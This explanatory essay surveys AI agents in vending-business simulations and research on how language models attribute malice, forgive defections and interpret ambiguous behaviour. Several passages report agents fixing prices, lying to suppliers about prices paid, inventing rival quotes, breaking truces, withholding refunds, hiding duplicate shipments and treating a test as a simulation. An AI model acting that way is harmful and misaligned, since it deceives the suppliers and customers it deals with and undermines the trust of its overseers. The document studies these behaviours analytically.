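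Waiting matters even more when a lot of money is at stake. If a complaint would recover $2,000 rather than $50, the threshold for accusing drops to 9%, which is just low enough to allow an accusation on the first morning, when nine in ten of the suspects are innocent. An agent that considers only accusing or doing nothing will therefore accuse too early, because waiting a week and then accusing whoever is left loses less than $1 on average, compared with $181 for accusing straight away.

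The agent can also ask for a tracking number. Suppose 90% of honest suppliers can provide a working one and only 5% of frauds can. If the supplier provides one on the first morning, the chance of fraud falls from 9% to below 1%. If the supplier can't, the chance rises to 49%, so the agent learns about as much from one polite email as from two days of waiting. If the goods are still missing two days later, the chance is about 91%, and the agent can complain with some confidence. These figures assume that honest suppliers with late parcels are as likely to have a working number as other honest suppliers, which is probably optimistic.

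Bankruptcies make it less likely that a missing order is fraud. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 orders go to honest firms that fail before they can ship. After a week, the missing orders would come from 20 frauds, 5 bankrupt firms and about one slow one. The chance of fraud is then 77%, below the 80% threshold, so the accusation is not worth making. The agent should first find out whether the firm still exists.

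The same formula applies to other choices, such as whether to pay. Turning down an honest offer might cost an agent $20 in time spent looking for another one, while paying for a fraudulent membership cost Opus 4.8 over $9,000. With those costs, an agent should refuse once the chance of fraud is above about 0.2%. Slight suspicion is therefore enough reason not to pay, even though calling somebody a thief requires strong evidence. This means agents can become more careful with money without becoming more accusatory. GPT-5.1, for example, could have asked for the order specification before it paid.

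### The agents began to lie

Through 2026, Andon Labs' reports focused increasingly on how the agents treated suppliers, customers and rivals. Andon Labs recalled in May that Claude Opus 4.6 and two later models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over a rival's supplies to dictate its prices. Opus 4.6 had been the first Claude model to show this pattern, in February. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no instances of the other tactics. Although more honest than those models, Opus 4.8 was also the one that sent so much money to fraudsters.

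The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 invented a rival distributor with lower prices to get a discount from a supplier. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered describing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

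Claude Opus 5 invented competing quotes too. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces with rival agents in the Arena, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch passage in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, so a rival that accused it of trickery would have been right. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting its rivals by one cent could take most of their sales.

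Opus 5 also ignored customers who wanted refunds. Over six Arena runs it paid out $8.54 in total, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so Opus 5 gained very little by withholding refunds. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty. That reasoning is callous, but it doesn't involve hostile attribution, such as suspecting customers of making up their complaints.

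In September, Andon Labs examined three newer models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its standard for what counts as a lie is sensible. Because models often misremember prices, a false statement counts only if the true figure was in the model's context window when the model wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

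All three models lied to suppliers by this standard. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for but didn't get. The new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list. In the reasoning that Andon Labs quotes for this, the model calculates target prices and doesn't complain about the supplier. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

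Opus 5.5 did improve on Opus 5 in avoiding collusion. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Lying doesn't seem necessary for a high score, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied and averaged $15,515, compared with $9,235 for Opus 5.5.

It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to real commerce. The instructions reward only money, and in at least one Arena test they also included a threat. *Andon Labs*, a reference page, says the prompt given to Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The models also often identify their setting as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". TechFeed notes that Anthropic assessed Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among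 its recent models. That assessment and Andon Labs' results could both be accurate, because a model that is honest in most settings may still lie in a game that appears to reward lying.

### Threats that accuse nobody

Opus 4.8 often threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. In one email it warned a competitor that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", because Opus 4.8 and an ally had deeper reserves. It then asked to return to the old prices.

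This email sounds nearly as aggressive as Haiku's letters to Everett, but it is about what will happen if the competitor keeps its prices low. It would make just as much sense if the competitor had cut them by accident. Haiku's demands rested on a claim about the past, and Haiku would have had nothing left to demand if it had found the goods.

One way to recognise a bargaining tactic is therefore to ask whether the threat would still be useful to the agent if the other party were innocent. No fact that Opus 4.8 could have checked would have made it withdraw its threat. To do that, it would have needed a different goal or a rule against coercing competitors.

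Some emails are harder to classify. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 also misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. Falsely telling a supplier that it promised a lower price can imply that the supplier is breaking its word. The supplier receives what looks like a sincere accusation, but the agent knows it is false.

Andon Labs' standard for lies would help distinguish bluffs from mistakes. The agent was probably bluffing if the trace shows that it had the true terms in its context window when it made the accusation, and probably mistaken if the truth was somewhere it never looked, as with Haiku's parcel. This won't settle every case, because an agent can overlook something in its context window, but it is a better guide than how angry the email sounds.

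### An agent that suspected the test

The newest results show suspicion again, this time about the simulation itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese news report from November, summarises a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it, such as that every product has a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up, treated customers' complaints as test questions, and suspected that its trading partners were fake.

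This is close to a hostile attribution, because firms do go bankrupt for ordinary reasons and the agent suspected that the designers of the test had planned it. It is less clear whether the agent acted on its suspicion. It placed only small orders, and so missed wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more than necessary because it bargained weakly. But Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the agent's reluctance to take risks, and the report also mentions a weak memory.

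Fable 5.2 finished twelfth with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. Fable 5.2 still did better than the earlier Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422 in Andon Labs' September results. Fable 5.2 may have lost money by being wary, but it's impossible to tell how much from the ranking.

The agent was also partly right. Andon Labs put the bankruptcies, cheating suppliers and refund demands into the simulation, and no real firm sent the emails. The same habit would do more damage in a real business. An agent that mistakes a supplier's bankruptcy for a trick may send a cold or accusing reply to someone who has just lost their company, and one that mistakes complaints for test questions may ignore a customer who is owed money.

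Including dishonest suppliers also makes the simulation less useful for studying hostile attribution. If a model accuses a supplier in Vending-Bench 2, it may have misjudged the supplier, or it may have guessed correctly that the designers included some dishonest ones. Reading the model's reasoning could help distinguish the two, but only if the model writes its guess down.

### How to count false accusations

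The figures in these reports cover lies, cartels, broken truces, refunds and money sent to fraudsters. They don't count false accusations, so they can't show whether models have stopped making such accusations since Sonnet wrote to the FBI. The later reports describe far more competent agents, and an agent that keeps track of its deliveries will wrongly suspect theft less often. But a false accusation could easily go unnoticed. An agent might wrongly call a supplier a fraud, buy from someone else and finish the year with a good balance, leaving one unpleasant email among several thousand messages.

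Vending-Bench 2 would be a good place to count false accusations, because its designers can know which suppliers are dishonest. A researcher could collect every email in which an agent alleges deliberate wrongdoing and check it against the supplier's hidden instructions. The researcher could then measure how often the agent accuses an honest supplier after something goes wrong, and how often it keeps paying a dishonest one. Both rates would matter, because a model that never accuses anybody would do perfectly on the first and might still pay a dishonest supplier $9,000.

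Agents in the Arena can also complain about each other to the management, and a researcher could compare each accusation with the accused agent's emails. The management never investigates. TechRepublic reports that every complaint gets the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", so the complaining agent gets no feedback on whether its accusation was correct.

Counting will be harder in Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, because models start their own businesses in the real world, where nobody has a list of which suppliers are honest.

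## Tests of how much malice models see in other people

Researchers have measured how much malice language models see in a stranger's behaviour, but nobody has counted how often agents wrongly accuse suppliers. The models generally see less malice than people do, which is hard to reconcile with the case of an agent that reported a $2 fee to the FBI.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), which used a story about a whistleblower.

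### A doctor who reports a colleague

The reader of the story is a hospital doctor whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In one version he tells nobody. In the others he tells the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate 12 statements about why Dr Bauer acted as he did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). There are three statements for each of four motives:

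- **Duty:** he wanted to do the right thing.
- **Concern for others:** he wanted to help others.
- **Self-interest:** he wanted to gain an advantage for himself.
- **Intent to harm:** he wanted to harm or humiliate others, or make them look bad.

The human ratings came from two earlier studies by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read it as something they had heard about later.

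Wu and Shi gave the same task to Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. For each version of the task, Gemma answered as 200 simulated respondents, each with an age, a gender and a student status. It rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on the version. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models from 2026 rated his intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did, and five earlier models rated it 0.69 to 2.35 points lower. All ten models also rated him as less self-interested and more concerned for others than people did.

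The data on the five earlier models came from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), which compared the version in which the doctor kept quiet with those in which he reported the fraud. Among people who read the story as a recent event, reporting raised the rating for intent to harm by 0.66 points. In the models, the change ranged from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.49. People seem to have suspected that someone who exposes a colleague may want to harm him, and the models mostly did not.

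Gemma didn't rate everyone charitably, though. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, it rated him lower than people did, even on duty and concern for others. The human ratings aren't correct answers either, because Dr Bauer is fictional, so the models may be too charitable or people too cynical.

### Did the model hide its suspicions?

A low rating might mean that the model internally represents little malice in the person it is judging. It might also mean that the model represents a lot of malice but its answer doesn't reflect it, perhaps because training has discouraged the model from calling a whistleblower spiteful.

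Wu and Shi tested this on Gemma with linear probes. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which it updates through many layers of calculation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for texts with a certain property and low for texts without it.

To find the weights, Wu and Shi described 70 everyday events, such as somebody reporting a problem to a landlord or a coach. They wrote four versions of each, which differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. They made one probe for each motive and checked that it worked on events it had not been fitted to. Then they applied the probes to the story about Dr Bauer, at the point just before Gemma gave its rating, and compared the probes' readings with that rating.

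The table shows the version in which he went to the authorities. A score of 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, and a score of 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest.

| Motive | Reading inside the model | Rating in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |
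| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The reading for intent to harm was only slightly above Gemma's rating, within the margin of error, and both were close to zero. If Gemma had been hiding a strong suspicion, the reading would have been far above the rating. For good motives, Gemma's ratings of Dr Bauer were much higher than the readings. Gemma even rated his sense of duty higher than that of people in texts that say outright that they acted from duty.

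The malice probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when an added sentence said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Some withholding is still possible. The reading for intent to harm was slightly above the rating in both versions that Wu and Shi had chosen in advance for this test, and it stayed above when they set the zero of the scale in two other ways. When the story stated the wish to harm outright, the rating was as low as 0.52 in one version, although the reading was at least 0.90 in all of them. So Gemma may understate malice that the text makes plain, even if there was little to understate in the original story.

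### One sentence about a grudge

Asking for a rating of malice suggests the idea to the respondent, so Wu and Shi also looked at free-text answers. In another of Brotzeller's studies, 201 people read about Stephan (Stephanie in some copies), an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. They then wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled the motives in all the answers without being told which ones people had written.

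This table gives the share of answers that named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. For each of the last two columns, Wu and Shi added a sentence to the story. In one column the sentence was about Stephan moving an armchair in his flat, and in the other it gave him a grudge against the colleagues.

| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair added | Gemma, grudge added |
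|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it inside the company | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Adding a single sentence about a grudge took Gemma from almost never mentioning malice to mentioning it in most of its answers. Wu and Shi didn't show that sentence to people, so we can't say whether Gemma overreacted to it, but its answers about Stephan keeping quiet suggest that it did. His silence protected his colleagues, so revenge is a poor explanation for it, yet 69% of the completions offered that kind of explanation. Gemma may have mentioned the grudge because it was in the story rather than because it explained what Stephan did.

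Other free-text figures were less stable. The armchair sentence, which had nothing to do with Stephan's job, raised the share of answers that named duty from 35% to 72% when he reported the problem internally. Small differences in this part of the study therefore don't mean much, but the grudge result looks sound because the armchair sentence had little effect on how often Gemma named malice.

### Turning the malice up

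Wu and Shi also steered Gemma, which means they changed the numbers inside it. They took the average internal numbers for texts about wanting to harm someone, subtracted the average for texts about duty, and added a fraction of the difference just before Gemma gave its rating. When they added 88% of the difference, Gemma's average rating for intent to harm matched the human average. In an earlier version of the experiment, random changes of similar size stopped Gemma from giving usable ratings, so the effect depended on the direction of the change.

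Steering Gemma's suspicion of malice also changed its ratings of other motives. The rating for self-interest rose almost to the human level, and Gemma overrated concern for others even more. The rating for duty barely moved until the change reached about 80% of the full difference, then dropped well below the human level.

The study used only one whistleblowing story and a close variant of it. Models' training data may contain a lot of praise for whistleblowers, so they might rate a landlord or a courier less generously. Wu and Shi could examine the internals of only one fairly small model. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but a different internal process may have produced them. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

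We also don't know why the ratings are so charitable. Wu and Shi tested a version of Gemma that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, but its ratings barely distinguished the motives, so the comparison couldn't show whether that training had made the ratings more charitable.

### The agents were in Dr Bauer's position

These results contradict the vending runs less than they seem to, because Wu and Shi asked only about the motives of Dr Bauer, who made the report. An agent that reports a theft is in Dr Bauer's position, and the supplier it accuses is in Dr Schmitt's. A model that readily assumes whistleblowers act from a sense of duty might be quicker to report wrongdoing itself, though no experiment has tested that.

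The age of the models doesn't explain much. GPT-4o, which ran the simulated vending machine alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is one of the five earlier models that saw less malice than people did. The 2026 Claude models were, if anything, closer to people than those five, but the comparison is rough because the earlier models answered all the questions in one go. Nobody has given the whistleblower story to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two models that made the accusations.

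### Being the injured party

Dr Bauer's colleagues lose nothing when he reports the fraud, whereas Haiku, according to its records, had paid $272.50 for goods that never came. Perhaps models are charitable about strangers but suspicious when they have lost something themselves.

The obvious test is a hostility questionnaire, which describes something bad happening to the reader and asks for an explanation. No published study seems to have cast a language model as the injured party in one. Lyu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large to score people's written answers to such a questionnaire, but a model can learn to recognise hostility in someone else's explanation without producing hostile explanations itself.

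Other studies ask models to describe themselves. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian. Most of the models got raised scores for suspicion on a hostility inventory. But on another questionnaire's vigilance scale, which also measures distrust, they averaged only 35 out of 100, their lowest score for any trait on that questionnaire. Some models explained that they were answering as an imagined, well-balanced person. These results don't show how a model would react to a missing parcel. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) includes a question about how the model would view the intention behind critical feedback, which is more relevant but still a self-description.

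Experiments suggest that a model's judgement of an event depends less on which side it takes than a person's does. In *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) had 48 students read 24 stories about one person helping another, from either the helper's side or the recipient's. The students rated the recipient's gratitude 0.756 points higher from the recipient's side. The same switch changed the ratings of 12 models by 0.047 to 0.727 points, and for 11 of them the effect was clearly smaller than in people. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents running on Llama 3.3 in a two-player game were less inclined than people to take credit for successes and avoid blame for failures.

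Models sometimes assign blame differently when they review a failure as their own rather than as someone else's. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 200 invented records of failed tasks in which the fault could lie with the agent or with something outside it, such as vague instructions. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. The verdict changed in 6% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record. When it changed, the model usually blamed outside causes when it played the agent and blamed the agent when it played the auditor.

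But the models rarely blamed a human user. In the 100 records that involved one, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both positions 94 times and never blamed outside causes from both. When the agent had been working with another agent, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes from both positions 32 times. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a harmful form of this deference, in which agents damage correct work after somebody falsely accuses them of a mistake. Agents in the office shops also gave way to customers. They may not defer to suppliers in the same way, because suppliers aren't users.

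Agents can also appear biased towards their own side when they are not. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), GPT agents tracing a fault through a chain of companies were right 6.1% of the time when it began in their own company and 37.2% of the time when it began elsewhere. Accuracy depended on the agent's distance from the fault along the chain, and the same pattern appeared when the whole chain belonged to one company, so the gap doesn't show that the agents were protecting their employer.

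The evidence so far leans against injury as the main explanation, but it comes from studies of gratitude, games and technical faults. None involved a model that believed someone had taken its money.

### A long record of failures

Wu and Shi's respondents answered questions about a short story, while Haiku had already done months of simulated business. Repetition might have turned a weak suspicion into a firm one.

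Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, tested part of this idea. They wrote 604 short accounts in which someone behaves ambiguously towards the narrator, and asked eight models to explain the behaviour. At first, 30% of the explanations were negative and 18% positive. But "negative" included misfortune, such as the other person having a bad day. Only 10% of the explanations involved negative feelings towards the narrator, while 18% involved positive ones.

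The researchers then had the narrator ask three more times, adding no new facts about the event. The models became more certain and interpreted the other person's attitude more charitably. A score combining the two, with zero meaning an even balance of friendly and unfriendly readings, rose from 3.8 to 17.7.

Asking repeatedly can therefore make a model more confident without giving it any reason to be, but it doesn't always make the model more hostile. These narrators were worried and wanted reassurance, which the models gave them. Haiku's conversation consisted largely of its own demands for money, which pushed it toward hostility. No experiment has yet varied the number of past failures and measured how much malice a model attributes to a supplier.

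### Suppliers as outsiders

Agents may also treat those they deal with as a rival group. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) summarises an audit in which many models reproduced the "us versus them" thinking found in people. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 agents into two groups and looked for the same thinking.

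In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by picking one of 13 options. The options ranged from strongly favouring one recipient to strongly favouring the other, so an agent with no preference should choose near the middle. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the agents favoured that recipient. This happened with all three sets of payoffs, which differed in how many points the other recipient lost for each point the group member gained.

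When the researchers then told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the choices moved back to the middle. The favouritism returned when the agents were unsure whether the others were human. Wang and colleagues argue that models have learned a norm of fairness towards people, which applies only when a model takes the other party to be human.

That could matter in commerce, because an email from a supplier rarely proves that a person wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, suspected that its trading partners in the vending simulation were fake. But Haiku addressed its supplier by a human name throughout. Giving an outsider fewer points is also different from accusing him of theft. Group bias might make an agent less generous to a supplier without making it think that he meant harm.

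### Mistakes that look deliberate

An agent might also accuse people because it overestimates how rational they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large dataset of real human decisions. The models overestimated people's rationality both when imitating them and when predicting their decisions. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) describes a later study in which AI systems overestimated how strategic people are.

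If an agent assumes that a supplier always acts sensibly and with a plan, it can mistake a forgotten order for a decision not to ship, and a vague reply for a tactic. Haiku, for example, called its supplier's replies "deliberately evasive". An agent that expected people to be muddled would find innocent explanations more easily.

This is only a conjecture, since neither study asked models to explain a mistake. There is also reason to doubt it, because Liu and colleagues found that the models' assumptions about how rational people are match what people expect of each other. If people also overrate one another's rationality, this assumption alone can't explain why an agent would accuse a supplier when a person wouldn't. Wu and Shi cite the finding as a parallel to their own because the models idealise people in both cases.

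### A grievance already in the text

The best-supported explanation is that models seldom bring up malice unprompted but readily use it when the text contains a reason for it. Wu and Shi tested this directly with the grudge sentence, and the effect was much larger than the difference between Gemma and people on the original story.

This test doesn't exactly match the vending runs. The grudge sentence gave a motive to Stephan, the person Gemma was judging, but nothing in the published part of Haiku's trace gives its supplier a motive to cheat. The grievance there was the agent's own, made up of accusations it had already written. The Gemma result could explain Haiku's behaviour only if a model treats its own earlier accusation much as Gemma treated a fact in the story.

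Models tend to build on an interpretation they are given. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 questions about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold. When the question came from the person involved, the models developed that person's interpretation in 36% of their answers, compared with 19% when an outsider described a similar situation. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. The study is small, one researcher coded all the answers, and the answers were collected in March 2025, but the result is consistent with an agent's first guess about a supplier becoming its later view.

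The test suggested earlier for Haiku, which replaces its old emails with a plain note of the facts, would also work here if researchers then asked the model why the goods are late. If the model alleges theft much more often with the emails than with the note, the whistleblower results and the threatening emails are compatible, because a model that starts out charitable could write one careless sentence and later treat it as evidence.

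## Accidental defections in repeated games

A shop and its supplier deal with each other every week, and each reacts to what the other did last time. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a questionnaire, which ends after one answer, the game lets a researcher insert one accidental defection into an otherwise cooperative relationship and measure how long the damage lasts.

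In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose a supplier can cooperate by sending good stock on time or defect by skimping on the order, and a shop can cooperate by paying in full or defect by holding money back. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both defect, each scores 1. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other side does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Cooperating can earn a player a higher total only because the other side can respond in later rounds.

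### How one slip becomes a feud

In the best-known strategy, tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but there the programs always carried out the moves they chose. If the shop and the supplier both play tit for tat and the supplier's van breaks down in round 2, the shop sees only that its order didn't come.

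| Round | Supplier | Shop | Supplier's score | Shop's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying the shop | Defects, copying the supplier | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

The two now take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. (The game scores an accident exactly like a cheat, which is crude, because a supplier gains nothing from a broken-down van.)

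The feud lasts until one player slips again, and that slip may make things worse. In every round of the feud, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both have cooperated, and they go on cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both have defected, and they go on copying each other's defections for 1 point a round. Another slip would then only restart the feud.

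If slips are rare and equally likely in both directions, the pair will spend half of its time feuding, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average is therefore

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who chose their moves by coin toss would get the same average score. Making slips rarer lengthens each phase but doesn't raise that average. If each player slips once in 100 moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds, so a short game may show no damage.

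Misreading the other player's move does the same harm as making the wrong move. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe the same cycle starting when one player mistakes the other's cooperation for a defection. This is closer to what happened to Haiku, whose supplier had shipped the goods. But a tit-for-tat player never retaliates more harshly than it was treated, and it cooperates again as soon as the other side does. Haiku kept increasing its demands, so its behaviour was worse than a tit-for-tat feud.

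### Forgiving one defection in three

The usual repair is to let some defections go. A *generous* tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability. Call the four scores T for cheating an honest partner (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being cheated (0). The forgiveness rate is then

min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)] = min[1 − 2/3, 2/4] = 1/3.

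Each term is a limit on how forgiving a player can be before cheating becomes profitable.

- **The occasional cheat.** A player who defects once and then behaves gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round it loses R − S, or 3 points, if the partner retaliates. With forgiveness at one third, retaliation comes two times in three, so the expected loss is also 2 and the trick gains nothing.
- **The constant cheat.** A player who always defects gets 5 when the partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't. If the partner forgave more than half the time, this would average more than the 3 points available from honest trade.

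The lower limit applies, so the rate is one third. A feud between two generous players then has a one-in-three chance of ending in each round and lasts three rounds on average, counting the slip itself. Each player loses about 1.5 points. With one slip per 100 moves, their long-run average is about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit for tat.

A generous player does worse than a tit-for-tat player against someone who always defects, averaging 0.67 a round while the tit-for-tat player gets 1 after the first round. The defector averages 2.33 against the generous player, compared with 1 against tit-for-tat. Honest trade would still have given the defector a higher score, but a defector who doesn't calculate, or who has many victims, may not care.

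The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that in 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of strategies that sometimes made errors, and a generous version of tit for tat eventually displaced the ordinary one. According to Discover magazine, though, the generous players could not establish themselves without help from stricter ones, which later disappeared. Forgiveness is therefore safest where something else already limits cheating.

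Unlike the cost-based threshold for accusing a supplier, this formula doesn't include the probability that the partner is dishonest. Forgiving at random makes sense for a player who can't investigate, but it is unnecessary for an agent that can ask for a tracking number.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), tested how OpenAI's GPT-4 responds to a single defection. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 that the game would last ten rounds. One of its opponents was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine.

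GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and did not cooperate again. The researchers changed the options' labels and order, the unit of payment, the cover story and the length of the game, but GPT-4 still tended not to resume cooperating after the other player defected.

GPT-4's repeated defection looks like a grudge, but it also raised its score. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting for nine rounds against a partner that kept cooperating, and would have earned 72 by cooperating from round 2. The partner ended up with 10 points instead of 82. Under standard theory, defecting throughout is the best strategy even against a shrewder partner if both players know which round is last.

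A further test suggests that suspicion wasn't the reason. When the prompt stated that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 had even less reason for suspicion, but it cooperated less, defecting in all ten rounds.

Research has found that people forgive more when they hear that other players sometimes make mistakes, so Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player can make mistakes. It began to cooperate again after the defection, starting in round 3 according to the paper's 2023 preprint.

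The sentence about mistakes may have partly corrected a false belief about the partner's intentions. But the prompt that announced a single defection also implied that the partner was harmless, and it led to more defection. GPT-4 may also have taken the word "mistakes" as a hint to forgive, whatever it inferred about the other player. It answered only with the name of an option, so there is no reasoning text to check.

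### Which models forgive?

A game with no known last round gives a fairer test, because forgiveness can then raise a player's score. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gave each match a fixed chance of ending after every round. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played against each other and against programs such as tit for tat, and successful players increased in number.

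The table shows how often three models cooperated immediately after a partner cheated them. In all three tournaments, each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

| Model | Mostly fixed programs | Same, with a random player added repeatedly | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Did not play | Did not play | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |

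Claude 3 Haiku forgave nearly twice as often as the formula recommends, yet its population grew from four to five over the tournament. The less forgiving GPT-4o mini shrank from four to three, and Gemini grew to six. Claude 3 Haiku's direct successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, threatened Adrian Everett for weeks. Either the two models differ a great deal, or willingness to forgive in a game is a poor predictor of how an agent writes to a supplier.

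GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate tripled when the other players changed, so these rates aren't fixed traits of a model. Both GPT-4o mini and Gemini also forgave more when a random player was present throughout. That adjustment is sensible, since a random player's defection doesn't help predict its next move, but it isn't quite forgiveness of an accident, because the random player wasn't trying to cooperate.

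Newer models look much harsher in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models and 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and argues that the Claude models forgive often enough to keep retaliation from becoming permanent.

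A forgiveness rate of 4.5% is too low to end a feud in practice, because two players who each forgave that rarely would take about 22 rounds on average to do so, and most of these games lasted ten. The rates also combine results against very different opponents. For example, a model that sensibly defects for nine rounds against a program that always defects adds nine cases of not forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros's figures count only the rounds just after a model had cooperated and been cheated, which is closer to measuring how a model responds to a single accidental defection. Affonso's frontier models played each opponent only once per game, so small differences between them mean little.

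Another approach is to ask which known strategy a model's moves resemble. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier to recognise four: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. Two such players recover quickly from an accidental defection without having to judge why it happened. The player who defected scores 5 and defects again, while the other scores 0 and switches to defecting. Both then score 1 and switch back to cooperating.

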